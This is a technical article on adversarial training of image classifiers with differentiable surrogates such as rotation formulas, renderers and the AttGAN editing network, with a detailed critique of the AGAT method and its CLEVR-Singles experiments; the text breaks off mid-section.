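# Differentiable surrogates for natural image changes in adversarial training

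## Why pixel-level attacks cannot change size, shape or texture

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more robust by searching for altered versions of each input that the model handles badly and training the model on them. Most work on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "horse" or "ship". The search usually changes the values of individual pixels by amounts too small for most people to notice. In real pictures, objects of the same kind also vary in size, shape, material and lighting. A classifier that resists small pixel changes can still fail when any of these change.

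Training against such changes requires a way to produce them, preferably a differentiable one. The physical process behind a photograph (objects, light, a camera) is rarely available for this. Researchers instead use a differentiable surrogate, a function that takes an image and a description of a change and returns an approximation of the changed image. The surrogate is often a neural network. Examples include image-editing networks, learned models of corruptions, face generators, 3D reconstructions and text-to-image models.

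### Adversarial training and the pixel search

A classifier f takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each label. Its output also depends on its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers. The loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. It is close to zero when f puts nearly all the probability on y, and large when f puts it on other labels. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

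The same calculus works on the pixels. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to x, and it shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the classifier do worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

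Here δ is a perturbation with one number per pixel, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation finds the worst version of each training image for the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions.

S is nearly always a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a radius ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes add up. For small colour photographs, the common L∞ radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files usually use for brightness.

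Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard inner search. It starts from a random δ inside the ball and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε)

In this line g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and sign keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full α. The clipping is the projection, which brings any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. (Implementations also keep x + δ between 0 and 1.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained with ten steps of 2/255 under the 8/255 limit. Ten such steps could move a pixel 20/255 from its starting value, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit.

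PGD works well on such a messy function, even though the method seems crude. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case inside the ball, though a rare worse point could still exist.

The approach has improved considerably over nine years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same attacks. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% of attacked ones at the 8/255 limit. However, across the leaderboard's entries for this dataset and limit, robust models score on average 7.6 percentage points lower on unaltered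 images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

All of this works because the changed image is simply x + δ. This formula is exact, so if we add 0.01 to a pixel, the classifier receives the image with that pixel 0.01 brighter. Each entry of δ changes only its own pixel, and by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to δ equals the gradient with respect to the pixels, which any neural-network library already computes.

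### A square that grows by four pixels

Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has a background of value 0.2 and a central square of 20 by 20 pixels with value 0.8. Enlarging the square to 24 by 24 looks like a minor change to a person, but it raises 24² − 20² = 176 pixels from 0.2 to 0.8. Each of them changes by 0.6, about 19 times the 8/255 limit. The L2 distance between the two images is 0.6 × √176, or about 7.96. A perturbation within the 8/255 limit can reach an L2 distance of at most 64 × 8/255, or about 2.0, which requires changing all 4,096 pixels by the full 8/255.

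| Change to the image | Pixels changed | Largest change (L∞) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest perturbation within 8/255 | 4,096 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Square grows to 24 by 24 | 176 | 0.6 | 7.96 |
| Whole image becomes a uniform 0.5 | 4,096 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Square painted over with background | 400 | 0.6 | 12.0 |

Inside the 8/255 ball, a pixel next to the square can rise only from 0.2 to about 0.23, so no search can move the edge. Rounding off the corners to change the shape would also require pixel changes of 0.6. Texture can change slightly, because the ball allows a faint grain of amplitude 0.03, but it doesn't allow stripes or a metallic highlight strong enough to look like a different material.

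Allowing a larger radius does not fix this, because any L∞ radius large enough to include the bigger square also includes images with no square at all. The enlargement needs ε = 0.6, but at ε = 0.3 the search can already produce a blank image by raising every background pixel from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowering every pixel of the square from 0.8 to 0.5. An inner search for high loss is likely to end up near such blank images, and training would then push the classifier to label them "square".

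The L2 norm handles this example somewhat better. A ball of radius 7.96 around the original includes the enlarged square but not the complete removal of the square, whose contrast can be reduced only to a bit under a third of its original value. But the same radius has to be used for the whole dataset, and a 13 by 13 square of the same brightness can be removed with an L2 change of 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, which is within that radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that small L2 changes can hide small objects. In their example, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible.

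Tramèr and colleagues also measured how often pixel changes alter the digit people see in images of handwritten digits, where researchers routinely train at L∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4. Their automated method modified 100 digits within each radius, and 40 people labelled the results. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 21% of the images at radius 0.3 and for 37% at radius 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand at radius 0.4, the figure was 88%. One published defence was proven to have at least 87% accuracy at radius 0.4, but it agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as the right answer even when the edits had changed the digit people saw.

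A limit of 8/255 does not always preserve the label either. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that fooled their best model, and had three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 label them. By their criterion, 727 no longer fitted the original label. The panel was small and hardly independent, so the exact number should be treated with caution. Still, the result shows that faint changes to tiny, blurry pictures can make a deer look like a horse. Such changes cannot move a high-contrast edge by two pixels.

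A better distance measure could fix this if it placed each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since it could be used to classify any image by comparing its distances to labelled examples.

A norm ball in pixel space treats all pixel directions alike, but natural changes occupy very few of them. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a lesion in an X-ray that is slightly larger or smaller. Their method, which certifies robustness rather than training for it, shapes random noise using the differences among an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the data. This helps, but the directions it finds are still straight lines in pixel space, and changes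 in size do not follow straight lines. Averaging the images of the 20-pixel and 24-pixel squares gives a 20-pixel square with a grey rim of value 0.5, not a 22-pixel square.

Robustness inside the ball does not transfer to these changes either. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial training on pixels did not make classifiers robust to rotations and shifts. They point out that a slight rotation looks harmless but can be large in any pixel norm.

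### Searching over attributes instead

A better approach is to search over the properties of the pictured scene that vary, called attributes, such as an object's size, shape, material or position. A semantic perturbation is a visible change in one or more attributes that leaves the correct label the same. If α denotes the attributes of a scene and T the true generative process that turns a scene into an image, then x = T(α). The inner search should maximise L(f(T(α + δ); θ), y), where δ is a short list of attribute changes instead of a value for every pixel.

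PGD cannot run on this as it stands. *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2020) trains classifiers with an image-editing network as the stand-in and names two obstacles.

No formula can turn a photograph of a metal cube into the image the camera would have recorded if the cube had been rubber or a fifth larger. That image depends on how the new surface scatters light, where the shadow falls and what the original cube was hiding, and the photograph contains only part of this information.

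There is also no gradient with respect to the attributes. Photographing a larger cube gives one changed image, but no derivative to show whether the search should next try an even larger cube, a smaller one, or one made of something else.

A surrogate supplies both missing pieces at once. It is a function F, differentiable in δ, with

F(x, δ) ≈ T(α + δ)

Note that F starts from the image x and does not need the full attributes of the scene. (Part of the literature on attacks uses the word "surrogate" for a proxy classifier, a model that the attacker attacks in place of another. That is a separate idea.) With x′ = F(x, δ) for the changed image, the chain rule gives

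∂L/∂δ = (∂L/∂x′) · (∂F/∂δ)

The factor ∂L/∂x′ is the ordinary pixel gradient, taken at the changed image. The factor ∂F/∂δ measures how much each pixel changes as each attribute changes. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing gives one number per attribute. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) treats pixel attacks as the special case F(x, δ) = x + δ, where ∂F/∂δ is the identity matrix and only the pixel gradient remains.

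To apply the product to the square, let side length be the only attribute, and let F draw soft edges, so that a pixel half covered by the square gets the value 0.5. When the side grows slightly from 20, each edge moves outward by half the increase. Only the 80 pixels bordering the square from outside change, each at a rate of 0.6 × ½ = 0.3. So the derivative of the loss with respect to side length is 0.3 times the sum of the pixel gradients over those 80 pixels. If the sum is positive, enlarging the square raises the loss, so the search enlarges it. A modest step in side length can therefore produce a change 19 times the pixel limit.

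Projection also carries over, with a limit such as "side length between 16 and 24" replacing ±8/255. The perturbation set, meaning all the versions of x the search can choose from, is then everything F can produce within those limits. An error in F affects both the image and the gradient, so a model that is robust to the surrogate may not be equally robust to the real change.

### Formulas, simulators and examples

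How accurate F can be depends on what people know about the change. For some changes, such as rotation, they know the formula. Rotating a picture by an angle φ about its centre moves the content at position (u, v) to (u cos φ − v sin φ, u sin φ + v cos φ). The new positions mostly fall between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values, and this blending is differentiable. Engstrom and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the angle in this way. Here F is very nearly exact, apart from slight blurring and the corners that the rotation leaves empty. However, F rotates only the flat picture, and no formula on the pixels can turn the object itself to show its other side.

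Gradient search can work poorly even when a gradient is available. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface has many misleading local peaks, and that trying a grid of angles and offsets fooled classifiers far more often than gradient steps did. An alternative is sampling search, which draws several random changes and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs F to produce images but not derivatives.

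A simulator can render some other changes. Given a 3D model of a bus, for example, graphics software can draw it at any size and in any pose. But standard renderers choose which surface each pixel shows, and that choice changes abruptly. If the square from the example has hard edges, the derivative of each pixel's value with respect to side length is zero except where the pixel jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tried several ways around this while searching for poses that classifiers get wrong. They tried random search, and they tried finite differences, which means rendering the scene with an attribute slightly raised and slightly lowered, then dividing the difference in loss by the size of the change. Finite differences take two renderings per number, which is practical for the six numbers of a pose but impractical for the thousands of points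 that define a shape. They also used a renderer with smoothed, differentiable pixel sampling, but its images were of lower quality and it ran several orders of magnitude slower.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, went further and built a renderer with exact derivatives for lighting and the object's surface, so the chain rule can be applied from the loss through the image to the scene. In their comparison, a pixel attack at an L∞ distance of about 0.82 produces an unrealistic image, while changes to lighting or geometry at the same distance look natural. To build the renderer, they had to assume matt surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between objects. For a simulator that can be run but whose internals are inaccessible, *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates* (2020) describes training a generative network on samples of the simulator's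 output and taking the gradients through the network.

People know the remaining changes only from examples. As Robey and colleagues note, no analytic expression turns a street in sunshine into the same street in snow. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) makes a similar point about real-world changes in general and proposes learning F from pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other. The toy square had a formula only because its whole scene can be described in a sentence. In ordinary photographs, most changes of size, shape and texture also seem to be known only from examples.

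### Realism, coverage and an unchanged label

When F is an approximation, it has to meet three requirements to be a good one. A surrogate can meet any one of them while failing the others.

Realism means that the images F returns look like images the true process could have produced. Coverage means that F can reproduce the real variation, or most of it. A function that ignores δ and returns the original photograph is perfectly realistic but covers none of the variation. A pixel ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so its coverage is complete, but nearly all of those images are noise. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) had already made this distinction for image generators by measuring precision, roughly the average quality of the samples, separately from recall, how much of the real variety they span.

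Wong and Kolter test coverage on real pairs, each made up of an original x and its changed version x̃. For each pair, they find the allowed δ that brings F(x, δ) closest to x̃ and record the remaining distance. If that distance is large, the real change lies outside the perturbation set, and even a strong inner search cannot find it for training. Their separate likelihood test measures whether random draws from F tend to land near real changes. This matters more for sampling than for a worst-case search, which can find changes that random draws almost never produce.

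A changed image can keep its label and still look modified. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial images outside the norm ball by two separate conditions: people must give the changed image the same label as the original, and they must not rate it as noticeably more modified. In a study with 346 participants, six published attacks, three that shift colours and three that use diffusion models, all failed the second condition. This may be tolerable for training, because a classifier can learn something from a visibly retouched image of a horse as long as it still shows a horse, though it may also learn the traces of the retouching.

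The opposite failure, in which an edit makes the image look like another class, is worse, and realistic edits can still cause it. Among the 727 invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues, 39% were deceptive, meaning that most of the human labellers made the same wrong choice as the model. An editing network could do this more convincingly, by turning a wolf into a realistic picture of a dog. Whether an edit keeps the label also depends on the task. Enlarging a lesion doesn't change the label if the classifier detects lesions, but it should if the classifier grades them by size. Label changes are more harmful under the inner search than under random editing, because the search maximises loss, and an image whose true label has changed gives a high loss when the classifier labels it correctly.

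## Attribute-guided adversarial training with an image-editing network

Gokhale and colleagues built a training method around surrogates, called attribute-guided adversarial training (AGAT). The user names the attributes that may change after training, such as "material and position", and supplies ordinary training images. The method needs no images from the changed conditions. In the experiment on objects, the surrogate is an image-editing network, and the classifier has to name the colour of a single object whatever its size, shape, material or position. (They also tested AGAT on digits and on image corruptions, with formulas as surrogates.)

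### The loss behind the search

AGAT starts from the usual min-max objective, where the inner maximization searches over attributes α′ within ε of the original α. A classifier that solved this problem would do well on every image whose attributes lie within ε of a training image's. The surrogate F(x, α′) takes the new attributes instead of the change δ, which makes no practical difference because δ = α′ − α.

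They then search for α′ with a loss of their own. One part of it measures how far the edited image x′ = F(x, α′) has moved from the original x:

D = λ₁ ‖z − z′‖² + λ₂ ‖α − α′‖²

The features z and z′ are the outputs of one of the classifier's inner layers for x and x′. They summarise the information the classifier extracts from each image, so the first term is large when the edit changes these features a lot. The second term is the squared distance between the two lists of attributes. In the colour experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5.

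The other part measures how well the classifier's output for the edited image fits the label:

C = BCE(y, p′) + BCE(p, p′)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that is low when the predicted probabilities match a target. The first term compares p′, the classifier's prediction for x′, with the correct label y. The second term compares p′ with p, the classifier's prediction for the original image. This second term, known as consistency regularisation, penalises edits that change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It probably adds little on the colour task, because once the classifier labels nearly all the original images correctly, p is almost the same as y, and adding the second term roughly doubles the first.

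The combined loss and the update are

J = C − βD

α′ ← α′ − μ ∇J

where β sets the weight of the distance terms (0.25 in the colour experiments), μ is the step size and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to α′.

The objective stated at the start is to find the attributes that maximise the classification loss within a fixed distance. Because of its minus sign, the update instead minimises that loss and rewards distance, so it searches for images that are far from the original but that the classifier still labels correctly.

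This is unlikely to be a misprint. Gokhale and colleagues write that they minimise J to generate new samples, and that the classification term is there to keep the edited image in its class. The formula and the pseudocode match this description. They also write down PGD on attributes, an option they reject, and there they subtract the gradient in what should be a maximisation, which does look like a slip. The reading can't be checked against their code, because in March 2026 the public code page, *AGAT* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2020), still listed the training code and the colour experiments as "Coming soon".

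Suppose the search can choose among three edits of a red cube, with these invented values:

| Edit | C | D | J at β = 0.25 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same place, new material, misread as brown | 2.0 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| New place and shape, still read as red | 0.1 | 8 | −1.9 | −7.9 |
| New place and shape, with a blue cube added | 1.5 | 10 | −1.0 | −8.5 |

A search for the highest classification loss picks the edit that the classifier misclassifies as brown. AGAT at β = 0.25 picks the distant red object, which has the lowest J. At β = 1, the reward for distance outweighs the classification term, so AGAT picks the picture with the blue cube, for which "red" is no longer a correct label.

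The reversal helps because searches that maximise loss tend to find images whose true label has changed. AGAT's classification term steers the search away from such images, at least while β is moderate.

But AGAT uses the classifier still in training to judge whether an image has kept its label. If the classifier mislabels a good picture of a red rubber cube, C is high and the search moves away from that picture, although the classifier would learn a lot from it. An image with low C gives the classifier only a small gradient to learn from. Any benefit has to come from novelty, that is, from edited images with attributes that the training set lacks or shows only in other combinations. That makes AGAT closer to guided data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training set) than to adversarial training in the strict sense. Gokhale and colleagues describe the images as "novel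 and hard", but J does not reward difficulty, though some images may well be hard by accident, since distant features are unusual ones.

The update also doesn't enforce the limit ε. It includes no projection, and D grows without bound as α′ moves away, so only the number and size of the steps limit the search. The original objective's promise of good performance within ε therefore doesn't carry over to a classifier trained this way.

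*Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023), which combines attribute changes with pixel attacks, criticizes attribute attacks of this kind for causing only a limited fall in accuracy, especially when few attributes are available. This criticism fits this reading. The number of attributes may matter, but a search that lowers the classification loss shouldn't be expected to cause severe failures.

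### The algorithm step by step

The full procedure alternates between making images and training on them. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

1. Train the classifier on the original images for the first few epochs.
2. At regular intervals after that, pause the training and draw a sample of original images.
3. For each one, record the classifier's features z and prediction p, and give α′ a starting value.
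4. Produce x′ = F(x, α′), compute J, and take one step on α′. Repeat this M times.
5. Add the final x′ to the training set, with the label of the original image.
6. In the remaining epochs, train the classifier on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.

For the colour task, Gokhale and colleagues trained for 15 epochs. The first 5 were initial training, after which they generated new images every 2 epochs, using M = 15 steps per image. The number of added images was 30% of the original set. On a literal reading of the pseudocode, images are generated in epochs 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and training takes place in the odd epochs between them.

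PGD training attacks the current classifier for every batch of images. AGAT keeps an edited image in the training set after the classifier has changed, so the image reflects an older version of the classifier. This matters less than it would for a true worst-case search, because AGAT's images don't depend on finding the classifier's current mistakes. Reusing the images also saves a good deal of computing.

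It is hard to know how much the search contributes, partly because Gokhale and colleagues don't give the starting value of α′. It can't sensibly be the original α, because the attribute distance and its gradient would both be zero there. If F reproduces the original image well, the feature distance and its gradient would be zero too. Only C would still change α′, and it would make the image easier to classify. So the search presumably starts from other attributes, perhaps random ones.

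The other is the step size μ, which is 0.00005. Fifteen steps of that size move an attribute by 0.00075 times the average gradient. Switching an attribute from 0 to 1 would take an average gradient of about 1,300. The attribute term supplies at most 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 per attribute when the distance is no more than 1, which over 15 steps comes to a change of about 0.0002. The feature term could be much larger, since features have no fixed scale, so this doesn't prove that the search stands still. (The reported step sizes may not be reliable either. For the digit experiments, the preprint gives 0.1 for the classifier and 0.0001 for the search, and the published version gives them the other way round.)

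If the reported numbers are right and the feature gradients are modest, the final attributes are close to their starting values, and AGAT amounts to training on more or less random edits. Gokhale and colleagues don't report a comparison with random edits and no search, which would have settled this easily.

### GUD and M-ADA search in the opposite direction

Gokhale and colleagues compare AGAT with two methods that change pixels. They call the earlier one GUD, after its title. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image to work on other kinds, such as street scenes in a different season. Their search repeats the update

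x′ ← x′ + η ∇[ L(f(x′; θ), y) − (γ/2) ‖z − z′‖² ]

where the gradient is with respect to the pixels of x′, η is the step size, and γ is the weight of the feature distance. The search adds the gradient, so it raises the classification loss while keeping the features close to the original's. Volpi and colleagues reason that distances between features tend to follow differences in meaning. The pixels may then change a lot, for example when a greyscale image gains colour, as long as the features don't. Gokhale and colleagues describe the method as restricted to norm-bounded pixel changes, which isn't quite right, because its limit is on the features. Still, a search that adjusts pixels one by one is very unlikely to produce a well-formed cube in a new place.

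Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) built M-ADA on GUD in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*. They argued that GUD's feature limit keeps the new images too close to the originals, so they added a term to push the new images further away. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it, on the original images. It restores familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so raising its error moves x′ away from the original data. Their search tries to maximize the classification loss minus the feature distance plus the autoencoder's error.

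They also changed the training step so that the classifier first takes a trial step on the original images. The method then measures how the trial weights perform on each generated set, and updates the real weights using the losses on both the original and generated images. This favours updates on the original images that also help on unfamiliar ones.

AGAT's loss looks almost identical to GUD's, since both subtract a weighted feature distance from a classification loss. But one search climbs and the other descends:

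| Method | What the search changes | Classification loss | Feature distance | Further push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUD (Volpi and colleagues) | Pixels | Raised | Kept small | None |
| M-ADA (Qiao and colleagues) | Pixels | Raised | Kept small | Autoencoder error raised |
| AGAT (Gokhale and colleagues) | Attributes | Kept low | Raised | Attribute distance raised |

AGAT differs from these methods in both the editing network and the search, so if it does better, the published experiments can't show which difference is the cause.

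### AttGAN, an editing network made for faces

The surrogate in the colour experiment is AttGAN, a network that He, Zuo and colleagues (*AttGAN*, 2017) designed to edit images of faces. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images by competing with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones.

An encoder turns the face x into a compact description, and a decoder produces an image from that description and a list of desired attributes. He et al. used 13 attributes, each either on or off, including baldness, eyeglasses and an open mouth. The attributes enter only at the decoder, so a search like AGAT's can encode an image once and then follow gradients through the decoder.

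Nobody has photographs of the same person with every combination of attributes, so AttGAN can't learn by comparing its edits with the right answers. He and colleagues trained it with three substitutes:

- An attribute classifier, trained on real faces, has to find the desired attributes in the edited picture.
- The decoder has to reproduce the original face when it receives the original attributes.
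- The discriminator has to find the edited picture realistic.

He and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Without the attribute classifier, the network returned the original face. Without the reconstruction loss, the attributes were right but the faces turned into different people. Without the discriminator, the pictures again looked like the originals, with some noise. They suspect the network had learned to fool the attribute classifier with the noise, as a pixel attack would. An editing network can therefore fool an attribute classifier without making the edit, and the discriminator is the main protection against this.

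AttGAN suits a gradient search because it is differentiable in the attributes and its edits change smoothly with them. Although it is trained on attributes that are fully on or off, He and colleagues found that values in between produce gradual changes. For example, an intermediate value for glasses produces a faint pair.

The network often fails at edits that need a large change in appearance, such as making someone with a full head of hair bald. According to He and colleagues, an older face editor turned men into women when asked for blond hair, because most blond people in its training data were women. Their own network did better on this, but no editing network can separate two attributes that always occur together in its training data.

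### A dataset of single objects

To test AGAT on objects, Gokhale and colleagues made a dataset called CLEVR-Singles. Its parent, CLEVR, consists of computer-rendered scenes with up to ten simple objects, which come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, as *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) lists them. CLEVR-Singles has one object per picture and adds pyramids and a medium size. The attributes that can vary are

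- shape: cube, sphere, cylinder or pyramid
- size: small, medium or large, with a large object twice as tall as a small one
- material: rubber or metal
- position: northwest, northeast, southwest or southeast

The label is the colour, one of the original eight. The object stands at a random point within its quadrant and at a random angle, and the lights and camera also move a little. The dataset has 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

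Four shapes, three sizes, two materials and four positions make 13 switches, by coincidence the same number as for faces. Gokhale and colleagues trained a separate AttGAN for each experiment, on that experiment's training images only. In each, the test images have combinations of attributes that never occur in training:

| Experiment | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position | Small in NW, medium in NE, large in SE | Small in SE, medium in NW, large in SW |
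| Material and position | Metal and rubber, each in NW and NE | Metal and rubber, each in SW and SE |

The classifier is a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The results, as percentages of test images with the right colour, were:

| Training method | Training combinations | Size and position | Material and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.81 | 89.92 | 59.90 |
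| GUD | 99.94 | 93.69 | 65.03 |
| M-ADA | 99.96 | 94.52 | 65.50 |
| AGAT with AttGAN | 99.97 | 95.22 | 69.49 |

AGAT has the highest accuracy in every column and loses none on the familiar combinations. It leads M-ADA by 0.70 points in the size experiment and 3.99 in the material experiment. Gokhale and colleagues report a 5-point boost in the material experiment, which slightly overstates the lead over the best baseline and understates the 9.59-point gain over ordinary training. Pixel changes alone improve on ordinary training by 4.60 points in the size experiment, compared with AGAT's 5.30, and by 5.60 points in the material experiment, compared with AGAT's 9.59.

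The smaller lead, 0.70 points, may be chance. If the three test combinations make up a quarter of the 10,000 test images, as they would if the scenes were random, that lead is about 18 images. The table also gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later method without attribute switches, repeats every experiment with five random seeds. When its own variants were trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches, their average accuracy had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.9 points. Those experiments used different images and larger networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lead of 4 points is probably real and a lead of 0.7 could easily disappear.

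### Both experiments mainly test position

The "material and position" test images are new only in that the objects stand in the south. Despite the name, the classifier meets no new materials, since metal and rubber both occur in training, in equal variety, and each occurs in both of the northern quadrants. Gokhale and colleagues motivate the work with a classifier that sees red metal cubes in training and then has to recognise red rubber ones, but neither experiment withholds a material, shape or size.

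The size experiment includes new pairings, such as a small object where only large ones appeared in training, but a third of its test combinations, the large objects in the southwest, are in a quadrant that was empty throughout training. If the ordinary classifier failed only on that third, and at the 40.1% rate it shows on unfamiliar quadrants in the material experiment, its overall error would be about 13%. The actual error is 10.1%. The two training sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but position alone could explain nearly all of the difficulty.

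The classifier's design probably explains why a change of place makes it misjudge colour. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so they respond to red paint in the south much as in the north. But the fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for each region of the picture. The southern regions show mostly empty floor during training, which provides few examples for adjusting their weights to recognise red. A network that averages over all regions before classifying would probably lose far less accuracy, even without adversarial training.

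Colour is also easy to recognise when other properties change. *Transparency by Design* (2018) trained a model on a version of CLEVR that withholds certain combinations of shape and colour. The model relied heavily on familiar colours to name shapes, but did not need familiar shapes to name colours. Classifying *shape* under new colours and materials would therefore have been a harder test of AGAT, and more relevant to the changes that pixel methods can't make.

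Position is the attribute that least needs an editing network, because shifting the whole picture moves the object, and a shift has a simple, differentiable formula. The shift isn't exact here, since an object nearer the camera should also look larger, but it would put coloured objects in the south. Random shifts would have been a fair baseline, but the colour experiments don't include one.

AttGAN, however, is poorly suited to supplying the missing positions. In the material experiment, none of its training images contain an object in the south, so the switches for southwest and southeast are always off, and the attribute classifier has no examples in which either should be on. If the desired attributes also come from the training data, as in He and colleagues' design, the decoder is never trained with either switch on, so turning one on has no learned effect.

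The size experiment also has the problem of the blond men, because size and position always vary together in its images. Small objects are always in the northwest, medium ones in the northeast and large ones in the southeast. No network can learn from these images whether the "small" switch refers to the object's size or its position. An edit from small to large might enlarge the object, move it to the southeast, or do some of both. Gokhale and colleagues show example edits of single attributes for size, shape and material, but not for position, which both experiments depend on.

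This makes AGAT's gain of nearly 10 points over ordinary training in the material experiment somewhat puzzling. It may partly be that almost any disturbance helps, since GUD and M-ADA gain more than 5 points with pixel changes, which can also affect the southern regions. AttGAN may also put objects, or pieces of them, in places where the training images have none. The results don't report where objects ended up in its edits, though this would be simple to count. Even with the gain, AGAT gets 30.5% of the colours wrong on these test images, compared with 0.03% on familiar combinations.

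### Edits with several objects

AttGAN trained only on pictures of single objects, yet some of its edits contain two or more. Gokhale and colleagues show examples at two values of β. The extra objects have the same colour at the lower value, but objects of different colours appear in one picture at the higher value.

Gokhale and colleagues take the extra objects as a good sign, because the network is producing scenes that the training data lacks. Two red objects are harmless for this task, since "red" is still the right answer. But an image with a red object beside a blue one also enters the training set with the original's label, so the classifier learns to label a scene with plenty of blue in it as red. They acknowledge that a high β increases classification error for this reason, and recommend choosing β with care. They don't report how often mixed colours occurred at 0.25, the value they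 used for the results.

Both effects are fairly unsurprising given the set-up. The search treats the 13 switches as independent, and no step ensures that exactly one position is on. So α′ can specify an object in the northwest and the northeast at once, and it is reasonable for the network to produce two objects. Similarly, α′ can specify something that is half cube and half sphere. A faint pair of glasses makes sense on a face, but half a cube has no obvious counterpart in a real scene.

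Colour isn't one of the editable attributes, so AttGAN learns to preserve it only through the reconstruction loss, which applies when the attributes are unchanged. He and colleagues expect the network to preserve such details in real edits too, and on faces it mostly does. There is less reason to expect this when attribute lists are far outside the training data, which is where a high β pushes the search. Adding colour to the list and holding it fixed during the search would directly instruct the network to keep the label, as would a rule that allows only one position at a time.

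A list of on/off attributes also limits which image changes the user can request. Gokhale's later *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses captions to change images instead.

### The true images were available

Gokhale and colleagues could have checked AttGAN's edits of CLEVR-Singles images against the true result of each change, which is impossible for photographs. They rendered the dataset with Blender, a free 3D graphics program, at about 5 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and saved a description of every scene. They could have changed the material in a description from metal to rubber, kept the lights and camera fixed, rendered the scene again, and compared the result with AttGAN's edit of the original image. A thousand such comparisons would take under an hour and a half of rendering. The comparisons would have measured realism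 and coverage separately for each attribute, and checking the object's colour would have shown what share of edits had a wrong label.

The renderer could also have replaced AttGAN during training. Adding 30% to the full set of 50,000 images would require 15,000 renderings, or about 21 hours. Blender provides no gradient here, but it could have rendered images with random attributes or candidates for a sampling search. Training a classifier on those images would show how much of the remaining 30.5% error comes from AttGAN's mistakes and how much would persist with perfect edits.

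The appendix describes the rendering in detail and shows more of AttGAN's pictures, but doesn't compare them with true renderings. The 2023 follow-up instead uses digits, drawings and photographs, for which no renderer exists.

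## The same training with known formulas: rotation, blur and noise

Gokhale and colleagues also ran AGAT with formulas in place of the editing network, once on handwritten digits and once on small photographs. In the digit experiment, the same kind of formula produces both the added training images and the test images, so an inaccurate surrogate can't explain the remaining errors, though it might with AttGAN.

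### Moving a picture with six numbers

The surrogate for digits is part of a spatial transformer, a network component that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues designed in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) to straighten images before classification. In their version, a small subnetwork predicts the transformation for each image. AGAT drops the subnetwork and uses the search to choose the transformation.

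For each pixel of the new image, at position (x, y) measured from the centre, two equations give the point of the old image to read from:

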